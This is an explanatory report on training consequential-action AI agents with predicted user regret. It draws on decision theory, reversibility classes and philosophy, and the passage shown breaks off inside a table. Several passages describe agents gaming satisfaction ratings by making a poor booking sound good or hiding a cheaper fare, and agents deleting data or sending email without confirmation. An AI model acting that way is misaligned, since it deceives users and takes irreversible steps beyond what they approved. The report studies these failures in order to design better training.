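# Predicting User Regret as a Training Target for AI Agents That Take Consequential Actions

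## What regret means and where it could enter an agent's training

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for a person, such as sending emails, buying things, deleting files and signing forms. Developers shape its behaviour partly by training it on people's judgements of its actions, which are mostly made before anyone knows how things turned out. To train on predicted regret, developers would use a model to estimate how much the user will regret an action once its outcome is known, and would train the agent to favour actions with low estimated regret.

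A user asks an agent to book a flight for next month. The airline sells a nonrefundable ticket for $300 and a fully refundable one for $380. The user's plans may change, but they didn't mention refunds. If they fly, the refundable ticket will have cost them $80 more than necessary. If they cancel, the nonrefundable ticket will lose them the whole $300. The agent could choose the ticket the user would pick if asked, the one that would please them when the confirmation arrives, or the one they will still be content with in a month, and these can be different tickets.

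### Kinds of regret

*A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) describes regret as an unpleasant emotion of self-blame that people feel when they realize or imagine that they would be better off now if they had decided differently. *Experienced regret* is this reaction after a choice, whether it is a pang or a calm judgement that the other option was better. The user experiences regret when they have to cancel, lose the $300 and think of the $380 ticket.

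*Anticipated regret* is a person's own forecast, before choosing, of the regret they will feel. Zeelenberg and Pieters, building on older work by Janis and Mann, hold that people anticipate regret when a decision is hard and important and when they expect to learn soon how both options would have turned out. A traveller comparing fares might well stop to consider the refund terms, but one who has handed the job to an agent may never see the second fare, and so may never make the forecast. *Predicted regret* is a model's estimate of the regret a user will experience if the agent takes a given action. The estimate doesn't require anyone to feel regret, or the user to have thought about the decision.

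Decision theorists instead define *outcome regret* as the utility of the best option available in the state of the world that actually occurred, minus the utility of the option chosen. If utility is measured in dollars, outcome regret is $80 for the refundable ticket if the user flies, $300 for the non-refundable one if the user cancels, and zero in the other two cases. Which ticket has the lower expected outcome regret depends on how likely the user is to cancel. Zeelenberg and Pieters use "outcome regret" differently, to mean a feeling about results rather than about how one decided. In reinforcement learning, *segment regret* is the amount by which a stretch of behaviour falls short of optimal behaviour.

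Experienced regret and outcome regret can differ in either direction. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow an example from the economist Robert Sugden in which someone drives home slightly drunk, arrives safely, and regrets it the next morning. The trip went as well as it could have, so outcome regret is zero, but the experienced regret is real and arguably deserved. Conversely, the user who flies on the refundable ticket has an outcome regret of $80 but may feel no regret, since paying for flexibility was sensible. Experienced regret also can't be reduced to zero, because people regret the bets they lose and can even regret not having staked more on the ones they win. Since hardly any action is free of regret, a useful predictor would have to rank actions by how much regret they bring.

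Disappointment is the emotion closest to regret. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard distinction. People feel regret when they compare the result with that of an option they didn't choose, and disappointment when they compare it with a better result that the same choice would have brought in different circumstances. If the organisers call off the conference and the airline returns the $380, the user may be disappointed about the trip, but no other booking would have saved it. In a study of dissatisfied service customers that Zeelenberg and Pieters report, regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining. A developer who used complaints to measure regret would therefore capture a good deal of disappointment.

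Guilt depends more than regret on whether someone else was hurt. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 50 people to imagine leaving their shoes on a dark bathroom floor. In one version they trip and break a foot, and in the other their mother does. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt averaged 5.3 when they were hurt and 7.8 when their mother was. Regret was high in both versions (6.3 and 7.2, a difference that could be chance). Two further studies, one on remembered events, showed the same pattern. Regret therefore covers some harm to others, which matters for an agent that writes to the user's colleagues, but only harm that the user knows about and cares about.

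All of this assumes that the person who feels regret made the choice, but here the agent picked the ticket. Zeelenberg and Pieters treat personal agency as a precondition of regret. On a strict reading, the user could be disappointed in the agent or angry at it, but could regret only the decision to delegate. Matarazzo and colleagues dispute the precondition. In two experiments with 336 people each, participants read about a woman facing a career decision. They attributed strong regret to her when circumstances had forced her choice, however it turned out, but when she had chosen freely, they did so only if it turned out badly. This evidence is thin because the participants were guessing at a fictional person's feelings, but earlier experiments by Connolly and colleagues also found regret when a computer had made the decision. *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, by Stachowicz and Idzikowska, comes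 closer to the fare example. Its 212 participants read, among other stories, about a traveller who follows or ignores advice to wait before buying a ticket and loses money either way. Reported regret showed no overall difference between advice from an AI and advice from a human expert, but the regret scale was so unreliable that the result can only illustrate the situation. For training purposes, the strict reading is probably too strict, because a user can judge that the other ticket would have been better no matter who made the choice.

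### From human judgements to behaviour

The usual way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its outputs and use them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, they generate many outputs from the language model, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An agent's "output" is a whole stretch of behaviour, including the searches, the messages to the user and the purchase.

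Most human judgements come as comparisons, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the standard formula for turning them into scores. Given a request x, the probability that a person prefers behaviour y to behaviour y′ is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where r is the reward model's score. If the refundable booking scores one point above the other, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers it; equal scores give 50%. Fitting the model means adjusting r until the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. Where people gave ratings, say from one to five, a model can learn to predict the rating itself. In the last step developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one they started from, because a reward model is a stand-in for human judgement and grows unreliable on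 behaviour unlike anything people have judged.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside training on rewards that a program can verify, which works well where there is a right answer. A program can verify that a ticket exists, but not that it was the right ticket for this person to buy, so some human judgement is also needed. RLHF works the same way whatever question people are asked, so choosing a training target means choosing what to ask them and when.

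**Stated preference** is what a user says they want, or which of two outputs they pick, before they know the outcomes. For example, the user, or a paid rater standing in for them, chooses between two proposed bookings. Someone in a hurry may well choose the one with the lower price.

**Immediate satisfaction** is a rating at the end of the interaction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this rating as a forecast and models it as *foresight value*: the user's utility from what follows, averaged over the user's beliefs about the state of the world when the conversation ends. Because the agent has helped form those beliefs, it can raise its rating by finding a better ticket or by making a poor one sound good ("most airlines are flexible about changes"). The paper's alternative, *hindsight value*, averages the same utility over the beliefs of a separate model of the world, which developers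 can shield from whatever the agent told the user. In practice, the evaluator gives a *hindsight rating* after seeing real or simulated consequences.

Training on **predicted regret** has two stages. First, the developer collects *regret labels* from past bookings. Weeks after each booking, when the user has flown or cancelled, the developer asks whether they regret the choice of ticket, or infers it from what they did next. A predictor learns from these labels to estimate regret from the request, the circumstances and the action. Second, the developer trains the agent on new trial bookings. Training cannot wait a month for a label on each one, so the negative of the predictor's estimate replaces the reward model's score.

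Satisfaction and regret can diverge even when the agent does competent work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. The students rated the email task 3.7 out of 5 for success, and most thought the email was adequate or good. Yet all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the risky part, including one who acknowledged having told the agent to send the email once it was written. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", based on written comments, since the questionnaire had no regret item. Although 3.7 was the lowest success score of the five tasks, a reward model trained on the success ratings alone would have learned little about the students' objection.

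### Degrees of irreversibility

Agents can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to a professor. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that such actions matter more now that agents work through long tasks without supervision, because an early irreversible step limits every later correction and the agent usually leaves no record of what it did not know when it acted. Agents have already destroyed data their users wanted to keep. Common tests do little to discourage such harm, since some graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a credit card number.

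Few actions are as clear-cut as the email. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by what recovery would take. The examples below come from tools that Waghmare and Sufi tested. Programmers use Git, a version-control system, to record changes to files. Its staging area holds the changes selected for the next record.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example of an agent action | Suggested policy |
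|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Viewing the staged changes in Git | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the acting party can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Committing those changes to the record | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
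| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing Git's staging area | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No step can recall the effect or make up for it | Overwriting records in a database | Never act alone |

An email fails the last condition for R1 once somebody reads it, however good the backups are. The class also depends on the setting. In Waghmare and Sufi's trials, undoing a commit ordinarily worked but lost information if the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. Deleting a newly created table restored the database to its exact earlier state but also erased a row that somebody else had added in the meantime. The researchers could fully restore an overwritten record, nominally R4, when they had saved the old value.

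Their draft labels for particular tools are unreliable. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were changed to less recoverable. Only one of the 31 tools with the draft label R1 kept it, so the judgement that an action can always be undone seems the most likely to be overturned on review.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the reversibility of a proposed action from 0 to 1. Its system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores the sequence by its weakest step. A step that fully restores the earlier state can score up to 1, a step that compensates at a loss (a cancellation fee, for example) scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.8. On simulated airline bookings, it raised task scores for four of six agents and lowered them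 for the two strongest. Across three domains, it helped in only eight of eighteen combinations of agent and domain. The task scores measure completed tasks, not harm avoided, so they mainly show that blocking can reduce task completion.

On the five-class scale, the refundable ticket looks like R2. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a nominal refund isn't enough to show that an action is reversible. In this case, the user may have booked a hotel around the flight. In terms of money, the $300 ticket is R4, or R3 if the airline sometimes grants exceptions. Neither scale measures whether the user would mind. A traveller who is certain to fly saves $80 and loses nothing by making an irreversible purchase. Reversibility measures how long a mistake lasts, while predicted regret is an attempt to estimate whether the user will come to see the action as a mistake.

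### When one target is better than another

One training target is better than another if it produces an agent whose decisions serve users better, after accounting for measurement error and the agent's influence on the measure. To compare satisfaction ratings with predicted regret, developers could train one copy of the same model on each, have each copy book a few thousand trips, and judge which bookings left users better off by a standard that neither copy was trained on. A single cancelled trip proves little, because a sensible booking can turn out badly.

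Measurement error matters because regret labels arrive late and come only from the minority of users who reply, some of whom misremember what they knew at the time. Training on noisy regret labels can produce a worse agent than training on accurate labels for a slightly different target. The agent's influence matters because regret depends on comparing an outcome with its alternatives, and the agent controls much of what the user knows about them. A user who flies on the $380 ticket and never hears of the $300 one will report no regret. The label would look like success whether the agent had weighed the odds of a cancellation or had just hidden the cheaper fare.

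## Decision theory: when minimising regret changes the choice

Suppose the user in the fare example has a 15% chance of cancelling, and the agent knows it. On average, the nonrefundable ticket then costs $300 and the refundable one $323 (85% of $380), so an agent that minimises average cost buys the nonrefundable ticket. Whether an agent trained to minimise regret would pay the extra $80 for the refundable ticket depends on how the developer turns regret into a number. With the most natural method, it would still buy the nonrefundable one.

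### Expected regret and expected utility

Write u(a, s) for the utility of action a in state of the world s. The outcome regret of a in that state is

regret(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s),

where b runs over all the available actions. To get the expected regret, weight each state by its probability p(s) and add up:

Σ p(s) regret(a, s) = Σ p(s) max_b u(b, s) − Σ p(s) u(a, s).

The first sum on the right is the average utility someone would get if they could see the state before choosing. It doesn't contain a, so it is the same for every action. The second sum is the expected utility of a. Expected outcome regret is therefore a constant minus expected utility, so the action that minimises expected outcome regret also maximises expected utility. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) derives this identity as a special case of a more general regret rule, and *Weighted regret-based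 likelihood* (2013) mentions it in a footnote.

In the fare example, a buyer who could see the future would pay $300 in the 85% of cases where the user flies and nothing otherwise, or $255 on average. Subtracting that from the two average costs leaves an expected regret of $45 for the nonrefundable ticket and $68 for the refundable one. The gap between the tickets is $23 whether measured by average cost or by expected regret. The $45 is also the most that a cost-minimising user should pay to find out in advance whether they will fly, so asking about their plans could save them at most $45 on average.

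The identity holds only if the agent's action does not change the probabilities of the states. Ticket purchases might violate this condition, since people may cancel more readily when they hold a refundable ticket. If they cancelled 25% of the time, the refundable ticket would cost $285 on average, less than the non-refundable one, but its expected regret would be higher, at $60 compared with $45. An agent that minimised expected regret would then buy the non-refundable ticket, which is the worse choice if only money counts.

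Where the condition holds, a regret target can change the agent's choice only if the developer weights regret non-linearly, looks at the worst case, counts only regret above a threshold, or measures regret on a different scale from utility. The table applies the first three to the two fares. The last column gives the chance of cancelling above which the agent would choose the refundable ticket.

| What the agent minimises | Nonrefundable | Refundable | Ticket bought | Refundable wins above |
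|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $300 | $323 | Nonrefundable | 21% |
| Expected regret | $45 | $68 | Nonrefundable | 21% |
| Expected squared regret | 13,500 | 5,440 | Refundable | 7% |
| Worst-case regret | $300 | $80 | Refundable | 0% |
| Chance of any shortfall | 15% | 85% | Nonrefundable | 50% |
| Chance of a shortfall above $100 | 15% | 0% | Refundable | 0% |

The last two rows matter most for anyone who collects yes-or-no regret labels. For the same trips and outcomes, the labels favour the nonrefundable fare if users answer "yes" whenever another ticket would have been cheaper, but the refundable fare if they answer "yes" only when they have lost a painful amount. The developer may never learn which threshold the users had in mind. The choice is almost as sensitive to how regret is weighted. At a 15% chance of cancelling, raising regret to any power above about 1.3 switches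 the choice.

The refundable ticket still costs the user $23 more on average, so the developer needs a reason to think the switch makes the agent better. Money may be tight enough that losing $300 hurts this user more than 3.75 times as much as losing $80. That belongs in the utility function, and once it is there, the identity applies again and expected regret adds nothing. Non-linear regret adds something only if the shortfall itself matters, apart from where the user ends up. For example, if two travellers each lose $300 and have the same bank balance afterwards, but only one was offered a refundable fare and turned it down, only that traveller has anything to regret.

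The remaining possibility, a different scale, is probably the most useful in practice. Someone who rates a booking on the day may not have thought about refunds, and their answer a month later may reflect their interests more closely. Training on the later answer could then improve the agent, but the gain would come from measuring utility better and so wouldn't support minimising regret as a rule for choosing.

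### Guarding against the worst regret

Minimising worst-case regret requires no probabilities, which is attractive for an agent that has no idea how often a user cancels. This rule, known as *minimax regret*, is usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) states the rule as choosing the act whose greatest possible loss is smallest, using "loss" to mean outcome regret. He avoided the word "regret" because it is charged with emotion and suggests that the person always finds out about the loss.

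Savage uses the example of a ladder that may be defective to show why he works with shortfalls rather than plain outcomes. Replacing the ladder means a loss of 1 unit of utility. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it isn't. A person who guards against the worst outcome will throw the ladder away no matter how many tests it passes. Under minimax regret, a test can change the choice. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Following it carries an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound, whereas throwing away a sound ladder carries a regret of 2, so the person follows the test.

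The same contrast appears in medicine. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the economist Charles Manski considers a planner who knows the success rate of an existing treatment and has trial data on a new one. Guarding against the worst outcome means keeping the old treatment whatever the trial found, while minimax regret comes close to picking whichever treatment has the better record. But Manski cites a result by Jörg Stoye in which minimax regret ignores the data too, because patients differ on a continuous trait and the planner assumes nothing about how patients with different values of that trait compare. A developer who tailors an agent to each user, and assumes nothing about what users have in common, could have the same problem.

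Savage never fully endorsed the rule. It permits choosing at random, and for an even-money bet that American cars would have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970, it recommends tossing a coin, though Savage thought anyone would gladly bet against. In the fare example, an agent free to choose at random would buy the refundable ticket 79% of the time and the nonrefundable one 21% of the time, which holds the expected regret to about $63 in either state. A user would probably not be pleased to learn that their ticket was bought this way. Savage found the rule acceptable mainly where the largest regret it permits is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. Asking the user before deleting a folder meets that condition because it wastes a few seconds at most, but the fare example does not, because an $80 regret is not small compared with a $300 one.

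A different objection, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that an option the person rejects can change their choice among the others. Suppose the agent also finds a $60 charter seat that carries a $2,000 charge for dropping out. At a 15% chance of cancelling, the seat is a bad buy at $360 on average, and its regret if the user cancels is $2,060. But it would be the best ticket if the user flew, so it raises the regret of the others in that case to $240 for the nonrefundable ticket and $320 for the refundable one. Their worst-case regrets are now $300 and $320, so an agent minimising worst-case regret turns down the charter but switches from the refundable ticket to the nonrefundable one. Minimising expected squared regret produces the same switch. Expected regret rises to $249 and $272, still $23 apart, so minimising it leads to the same choice as before.

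*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) calls this kind of failure very common among rules built on regret. Not every extra option causes it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) shows that adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state cannot change a minimax-regret choice, so listing a $400 refundable ticket next to the $380 one would have no effect. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which adapts minimax regret to decisions made as information arrives, keeps a similar protection against options that are never strictly the best. To manipulate such an agent, a seller would have to advertise an option that looked excellent in one state, like the charter, and hope the agent considered it.

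Savage replied to Chernoff with a story about a committee that is about to order chicken for a banquet, hears that goose is also available, and compromises on duck. That is reasonable for people who disagree, and Savage interpreted the rule partly as a way for groups to settle differences. The reply is weaker when the agent serves one person. Savage also answered that the rule was a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot say what is best, and that nobody claimed it picked the best act.

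Menu effects also create an engineering problem. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent among three actions, but prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed. No fixed ranking of the actions can produce that pattern. A reward model that scores each booking on its own produces a fixed ranking, so a predictor of worst-case or squared regret would need the list of alternatives as an input, and somebody would have to decide what goes on the list.

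One solution is to fix the comparison in advance. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the menu that defines regret to differ from the menu the person chooses from. For example, a developer could always compare a booking with the cheapest standard fare and the cheapest refundable fare, and leave charters out. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* describes a simpler benchmark, the best outcome imaginable, which is the same in every state. This is too simple for the plain worst-case rule. The shortfall from a constant is utility with its sign reversed, so minimising the largest shortfall is the same as guarding against the worst outcome, and the agent throws away the ladder.

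### Regret as part of what people want

So far this report has used regret to score actions. In 1982 economists proposed that regret is also something people try to avoid. David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, started from evidence that people don't choose among uncertain sums of money as expected utility theory predicts. Bell suggested that the money alone may not fully describe what they get. A person who learns that another option would have paid more feels that as a loss, and may accept a lower return to avoid it.

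Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory, *regret theory*, in the same year. In their version, a person who gets x and has given up y has the *modified utility*

m(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)).

Here c(x) is the utility x would have had if the person had received it without choosing it. R adds utility for "rejoicing" when x is the better result and subtracts it for regret when x is the worse one, and R(0) = 0. The person picks the option with the higher expected modified utility. If R is linear, the choices are the same as under expected utility, for much the same reason as in the identity above. The theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility when large regrets weigh more than proportionally.

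Suppose c is money, rejoicing is left out, and a shortfall of d dollars reduces utility by a further d²/100. The nonrefundable ticket's modified utility is −300 if the user flies and −300 − 900 = −1,200 if they cancel, for an average of −435. The refundable ticket's is −380 − 64 = −444 if they fly and 0 if they cancel, for an average of about −377. This user therefore chooses the refundable ticket, giving up $23 on average to avoid the large regret of cancelling a nonrefundable one.

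The same function explains why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Ordinary expected utility has trouble with this combination, because buying insurance suggests a dislike of risk, while buying lottery tickets suggests a taste for it. Suppose $1 buys either a 1% chance of winning $80 or cover against a 1% chance of losing $80. Each purchase loses 20 cents on average. Someone who doesn't buy has a 1% chance of regretting being $79 worse off than if they had. On average, that regret is as bad as losing about 62 cents, while the regret of having wasted the dollar is only as bad as losing about 1 cent. So they buy both, provided they expect to find out what they would have missed. They also need to foresee their regret accurately, which people often fail to do.

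Regret theory also permits preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose a meeting may fall in any of three weeks, all equally likely, and three tickets have these final costs:

| Ticket | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $300 | $200 |
| B | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| C | $200 | $100 | $300 |

A, B and C each cost $200 on average. Choosing A over B risks a $100 regret in two of the weeks, while choosing B over A risks a $200 regret in one. When regrets are squared, one $200 regret is worse than two $100 regrets, so the traveller prefers A to B. By the same arithmetic, they prefer B to C and C to A.

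Many economists regard such cycles as plainly irrational. Their standard argument is that someone holding B would pay a dollar to swap it for A, another dollar to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. They would end up with the ticket they started with and $3 less, and the trader could repeat the same swaps indefinitely.

Loomes and Sugden rejected the charge. They argued that having A after turning down B is a different experience from having A after turning down C, so ranking the two differently is not a contradiction. Their later paper, *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, addresses the trading argument by extending the theory to choices among more than two actions. It shows that a person with cyclic pairwise preferences need not trade in an endless cycle or go bankrupt. In the table's example, the three tickets tie when the traveller considers them together,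 because each carries the same set of possible regrets, so the traveller has no reason to keep swapping.

This seems a fair defence of a person who can see the whole list. It is weaker for an agent that sees offers one at a time and keeps no record of what it has already swapped. The usual reward model prevents the problem because it gives each option a single score and so cannot represent a cycle. Trained on this traveller's pairwise choices, it would give the three tickets roughly equal scores. This would lose some real information about how the traveller feels, but that loss may be acceptable for an agent with access to their credit card.

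### The value of waiting

Another reason for caution about irreversible actions, independent of regret, is what economists call *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land, where development is hard to reverse and people may later learn more about what the land was worth. They showed that keeping the choice open has value even for someone who is indifferent to risk, as long as they will learn something before they have to choose again.

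Suppose an agent is tidying a user's online storage. An old project folder costs $10 a month to keep. The client has a 20% chance of coming back next month, which would make the files worth $80. The agent can delete the folder now, keep it for two months, or wait a month and then decide. The table shows each plan's gain compared with paying for two months of storage and getting nothing from the files.

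| Plan | Client returns | Client doesn't return | Average gain | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $20 | $20 | $20 | $12 |
| Keep throughout | $80 | $0 | $16 | $16 |
| Wait, then decide | $80 | $10 | $24 | $8 |

If the agent considers only deleting and keeping the folder, it deletes, but waiting is better than either. Waiting is worth $8 more than keeping the folder. That difference is the option value, and all of it comes from knowing in a month whether the client has returned. If the agent still wouldn't know by then, waiting would be worth no more than keeping the folder, and deleting now would be the right choice. Henry argued that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average tend to take the irreversible step too soon, because the average leaves out the value of what they could learn by waiting.

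Since the client's return doesn't depend on the agent, expected regret ranks the three plans exactly as average gain does. An agent that plans ahead and maximises expected utility therefore already has the right amount of caution, but training it on crude regret labels can remove that caution. Waiting leaves the user $10 worse off than immediate deletion 80% of the time, while deletion leaves them worse off than waiting only 20% of the time. If users report every shortfall as a regret, yes-or-no labels will teach the agent to delete.

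Option value is also a reason to avoid fixed cut-offs like POLAR's reversibility threshold, because how long an agent should wait depends on what it can expect to learn in the meantime as well as on how hard the action is to undo. Sometimes it can learn what it needs immediately by asking. If the user already knows whether the client is coming back, asking raises the average gain from $24 to $32, so the agent should ask unless the interruption costs the user more than $8.

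### Learning from mistakes that cannot be repaired

All these calculations assume the probabilities are known, but an agent has to learn them. The field of *online learning* studies programs that improve as they act repeatedly. It defines regret as the total payoff of a good benchmark policy minus the learner's total payoff, whereas segment regret applies to a single stretch of behaviour. A learner has "no regret" in this sense if its average regret per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, but its total regret can still keep growing. For example, if total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it can reach 100 units after 10,000 rounds while the average is only a hundredth of a unit. That is an excellent result for a program choosing which advertisement to show, but not for an agent if each unit is a wiped database.

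*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) traces the problem to an assumption behind nearly all such guarantees, that no single mistake does too much damage. Most algorithms with these guarantees learn by trying every kind of behaviour and seeing what works. In the standard model of online learning, actions have no permanent effect on the environment. Reinforcement learning does allow lasting effects, but its guarantees typically assume either that the agent can recover from all of them or that someone resets the environment after each episode.

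The scoring also hides irreversible harm. The standard model compares the learner and the benchmark on the same sequence of situations, even where the learner's actions affect which situations come next. If an agent deletes a user's archive in the first week, the benchmark policy is also evaluated without the archive on every later task, so the loss no longer shows up as regret after that week.

Plaut and colleagues change the objective. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, and "catastrophe" means any irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all the rounds safely. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is

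Π μ_t(mentor's action) − Π μ_t(agent's action),

where μ_t is the payoff in round t and Π means the product over all rounds. The goal is for this total to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds. It is far stricter than the usual goal. An agent that ran a 1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds would have a low average risk and practically no chance of reaching the end.

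Their first result is that, in general, an agent that rarely asks for help can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. Their second result is that the goal becomes achievable under two conditions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Second, the mentor's advice must carry over between similar situations, so that doing in x what the mentor advised in a nearby situation x′ is almost as safe as following the mentor's advice for x. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the resulting agent as one that acts by itself when the situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. The same paper considers a version that adds up irreversible damage instead of tracking the chance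 of a single disaster, which seems a better fit for an agent that might make many bad purchases but never a ruinous one.

The agent in this model never observes a payoff. It learns only from advice given before it acts, which in this report's terms is closer to stated preference than to regret. This is an advantage for irreversible actions, because a regret label for a deleted archive exists only after someone has lost one. Pooling regret labels from many users can reduce such losses, since one person's loss helps protect the others, but some users must still lose something before there are any labels to pool.

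However, the agent can only be about as safe as its mentor, and a user who approves deletions without reading them is a poor mentor. The second condition may also fail in ordinary use. Two folders called "old" can look alike in every respect the agent can measure, even if one holds the only copy of somebody's thesis.

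## Philosophical arguments about the authority of later regret

Training an agent on users' later verdicts makes sense only if those verdicts deserve more weight than what the users wanted at the start. Often they do, because the user has learned something since. But a choice can also change the person who makes it, and then their later contentment may show only that they have grown used to the result. Regret can therefore be evidence that a decision was bad or the thing that developers train an agent to minimise, and these two roles are easy to confuse.

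### When being glad proves little

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, compares a case where expecting to be glad of a choice seems a good reason to make it with a case where the same reasoning leads to the wrong choice. In the first, Harman can spend the evening working on a paper or going to a movie. She expects to be glad the next day if she works, so she concludes that she should work. In the second, a fourteen-year-old could reason that she should conceive a child now because she would love the child and be glad she had it, but she should clearly wait until she is older.

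The girl is mistaken even though her later gladness would be reasonable. Harman sets aside cases where the gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, such as taking a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices. By "glad", Harman means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, not being in a good mood. The young mother can see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that has her child in it because she loves the child. Before conceiving, the girl has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

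Harman concludes that *Reflection for Desires* is false. According to this tempting principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be in no worse a position to judge then, you should have that preference now. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer changes as people come to love particular others and become particular people themselves.

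In the second main case, which is more disputed, the parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether to get the child a cochlear implant, a device that helps many deaf people process sound. If they decline, they will love the adult their child becomes and won't wish that person had been different. Harman denies that this justifies declining, partly on the view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. But the case counts against the principle as long as the parents are not *required* to prefer declining, which is a weaker claim.

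A simpler objection to the girl's reasoning is that she would be glad either way. If she waits, she will love a different child, born in her twenties. Harman accepts that this shows the reasoning is faulty, but not where the fault lies. People who expect to be content with either option tend to say they can't choose wrongly, but the girl can. Asking which choice would leave her gladder wouldn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family worse off, but Mary would be intensely glad to have had it and only mildly glad to have decided against it. A reward model trained on how strongly people endorse their past choices would score having the fifth child higher.

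The reasoning about the paper works because the facts that will make Harman glad she worked on it also make working the better choice. Later gladness is therefore good but defeasible evidence that a choice is right, and attachment to a person is one thing that can defeat it. The gladness doesn't itself make the choice right, though anyone who thinks a good life consists in having one's desires satisfied could dispute this.

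Most of an agent's work is more like the paper than the pregnancy, since users don't grow attached to things like a nonrefundable ticket. But suppose an agent accepts a job offer for a user, who moves to a new city and a year later has a partner and close friends there. The user reports no regret, but might also have reported none if the agent had turned the offer down, so the absence of regret is weak evidence that a life-changing choice was the right one.

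Regret may be stronger evidence than contentment. Love leads people to be glad of worse choices, and Harman asks whether a "reasonable aversion" could similarly lead someone to regret a choice that was best in every way they should care about. Torture seems the most likely source of such an aversion, but a parent who accepted torture to save their child could hardly regret it reasonably. Harman leaves the question open. If there are no such aversions, a developer can learn more from a reasonable report of regret than from a report of contentment, at least when bad luck doesn't explain the regret.

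### Deciding for someone else

An agent's position toward its user is closer to that of someone who says "You'll be glad I did it", a justification Dana Howard (2015) examines in *Transforming Others*. Howard writes mainly about parents, and asks whether an action is a morally permissible way to treat the child, not whether it is the best thing to do. One example is a supposedly true story from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old circus clown said on television that his father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. If correctly predicting that someone will be glad were enough to justify acting on them, the father would have done nothing wrong.

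Some philosophers have defended predictions of this kind. Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom. John Rawls objected with the case of a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another. The patient later endorses the treatment, but only as a result of it. Howard agrees that approval can't by itself justify the act that caused it. But he thinks Rawls's objection is hasty, because piano lessons also cause the love of music that later vindicates them. What matters is whether the person ends up with reasons they can defend independently.

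Another weakness of the clown's approval is that it may be an *adaptive preference*, Jon Elster's term for a preference that shifts, without the person noticing, towards what is still within reach as their options shrink. The father broke the boy's legs to limit his options to clowning. However much he valued clowning, he had no way to tell his son's future gladness from resignation. Similarly, a user whose agent has moved all their files to a service that is hard to leave may come to prefer that service. Predicting regret is supposed to help most with irreversible actions, but this problem may be worst there because those actions remove options.

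Howard's remedy is to predict the person's attitude in every relevant future, not just the one the proposed action would lead to. The table shows what these predictions support. Milo is a bored boy in a children's book who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

| If one acts | If one doesn't act | Example | What the predictions support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad | Regretful | Working on the paper | Acting |
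| Glad | Glad | Giving a deaf baby an implant | Neither option |
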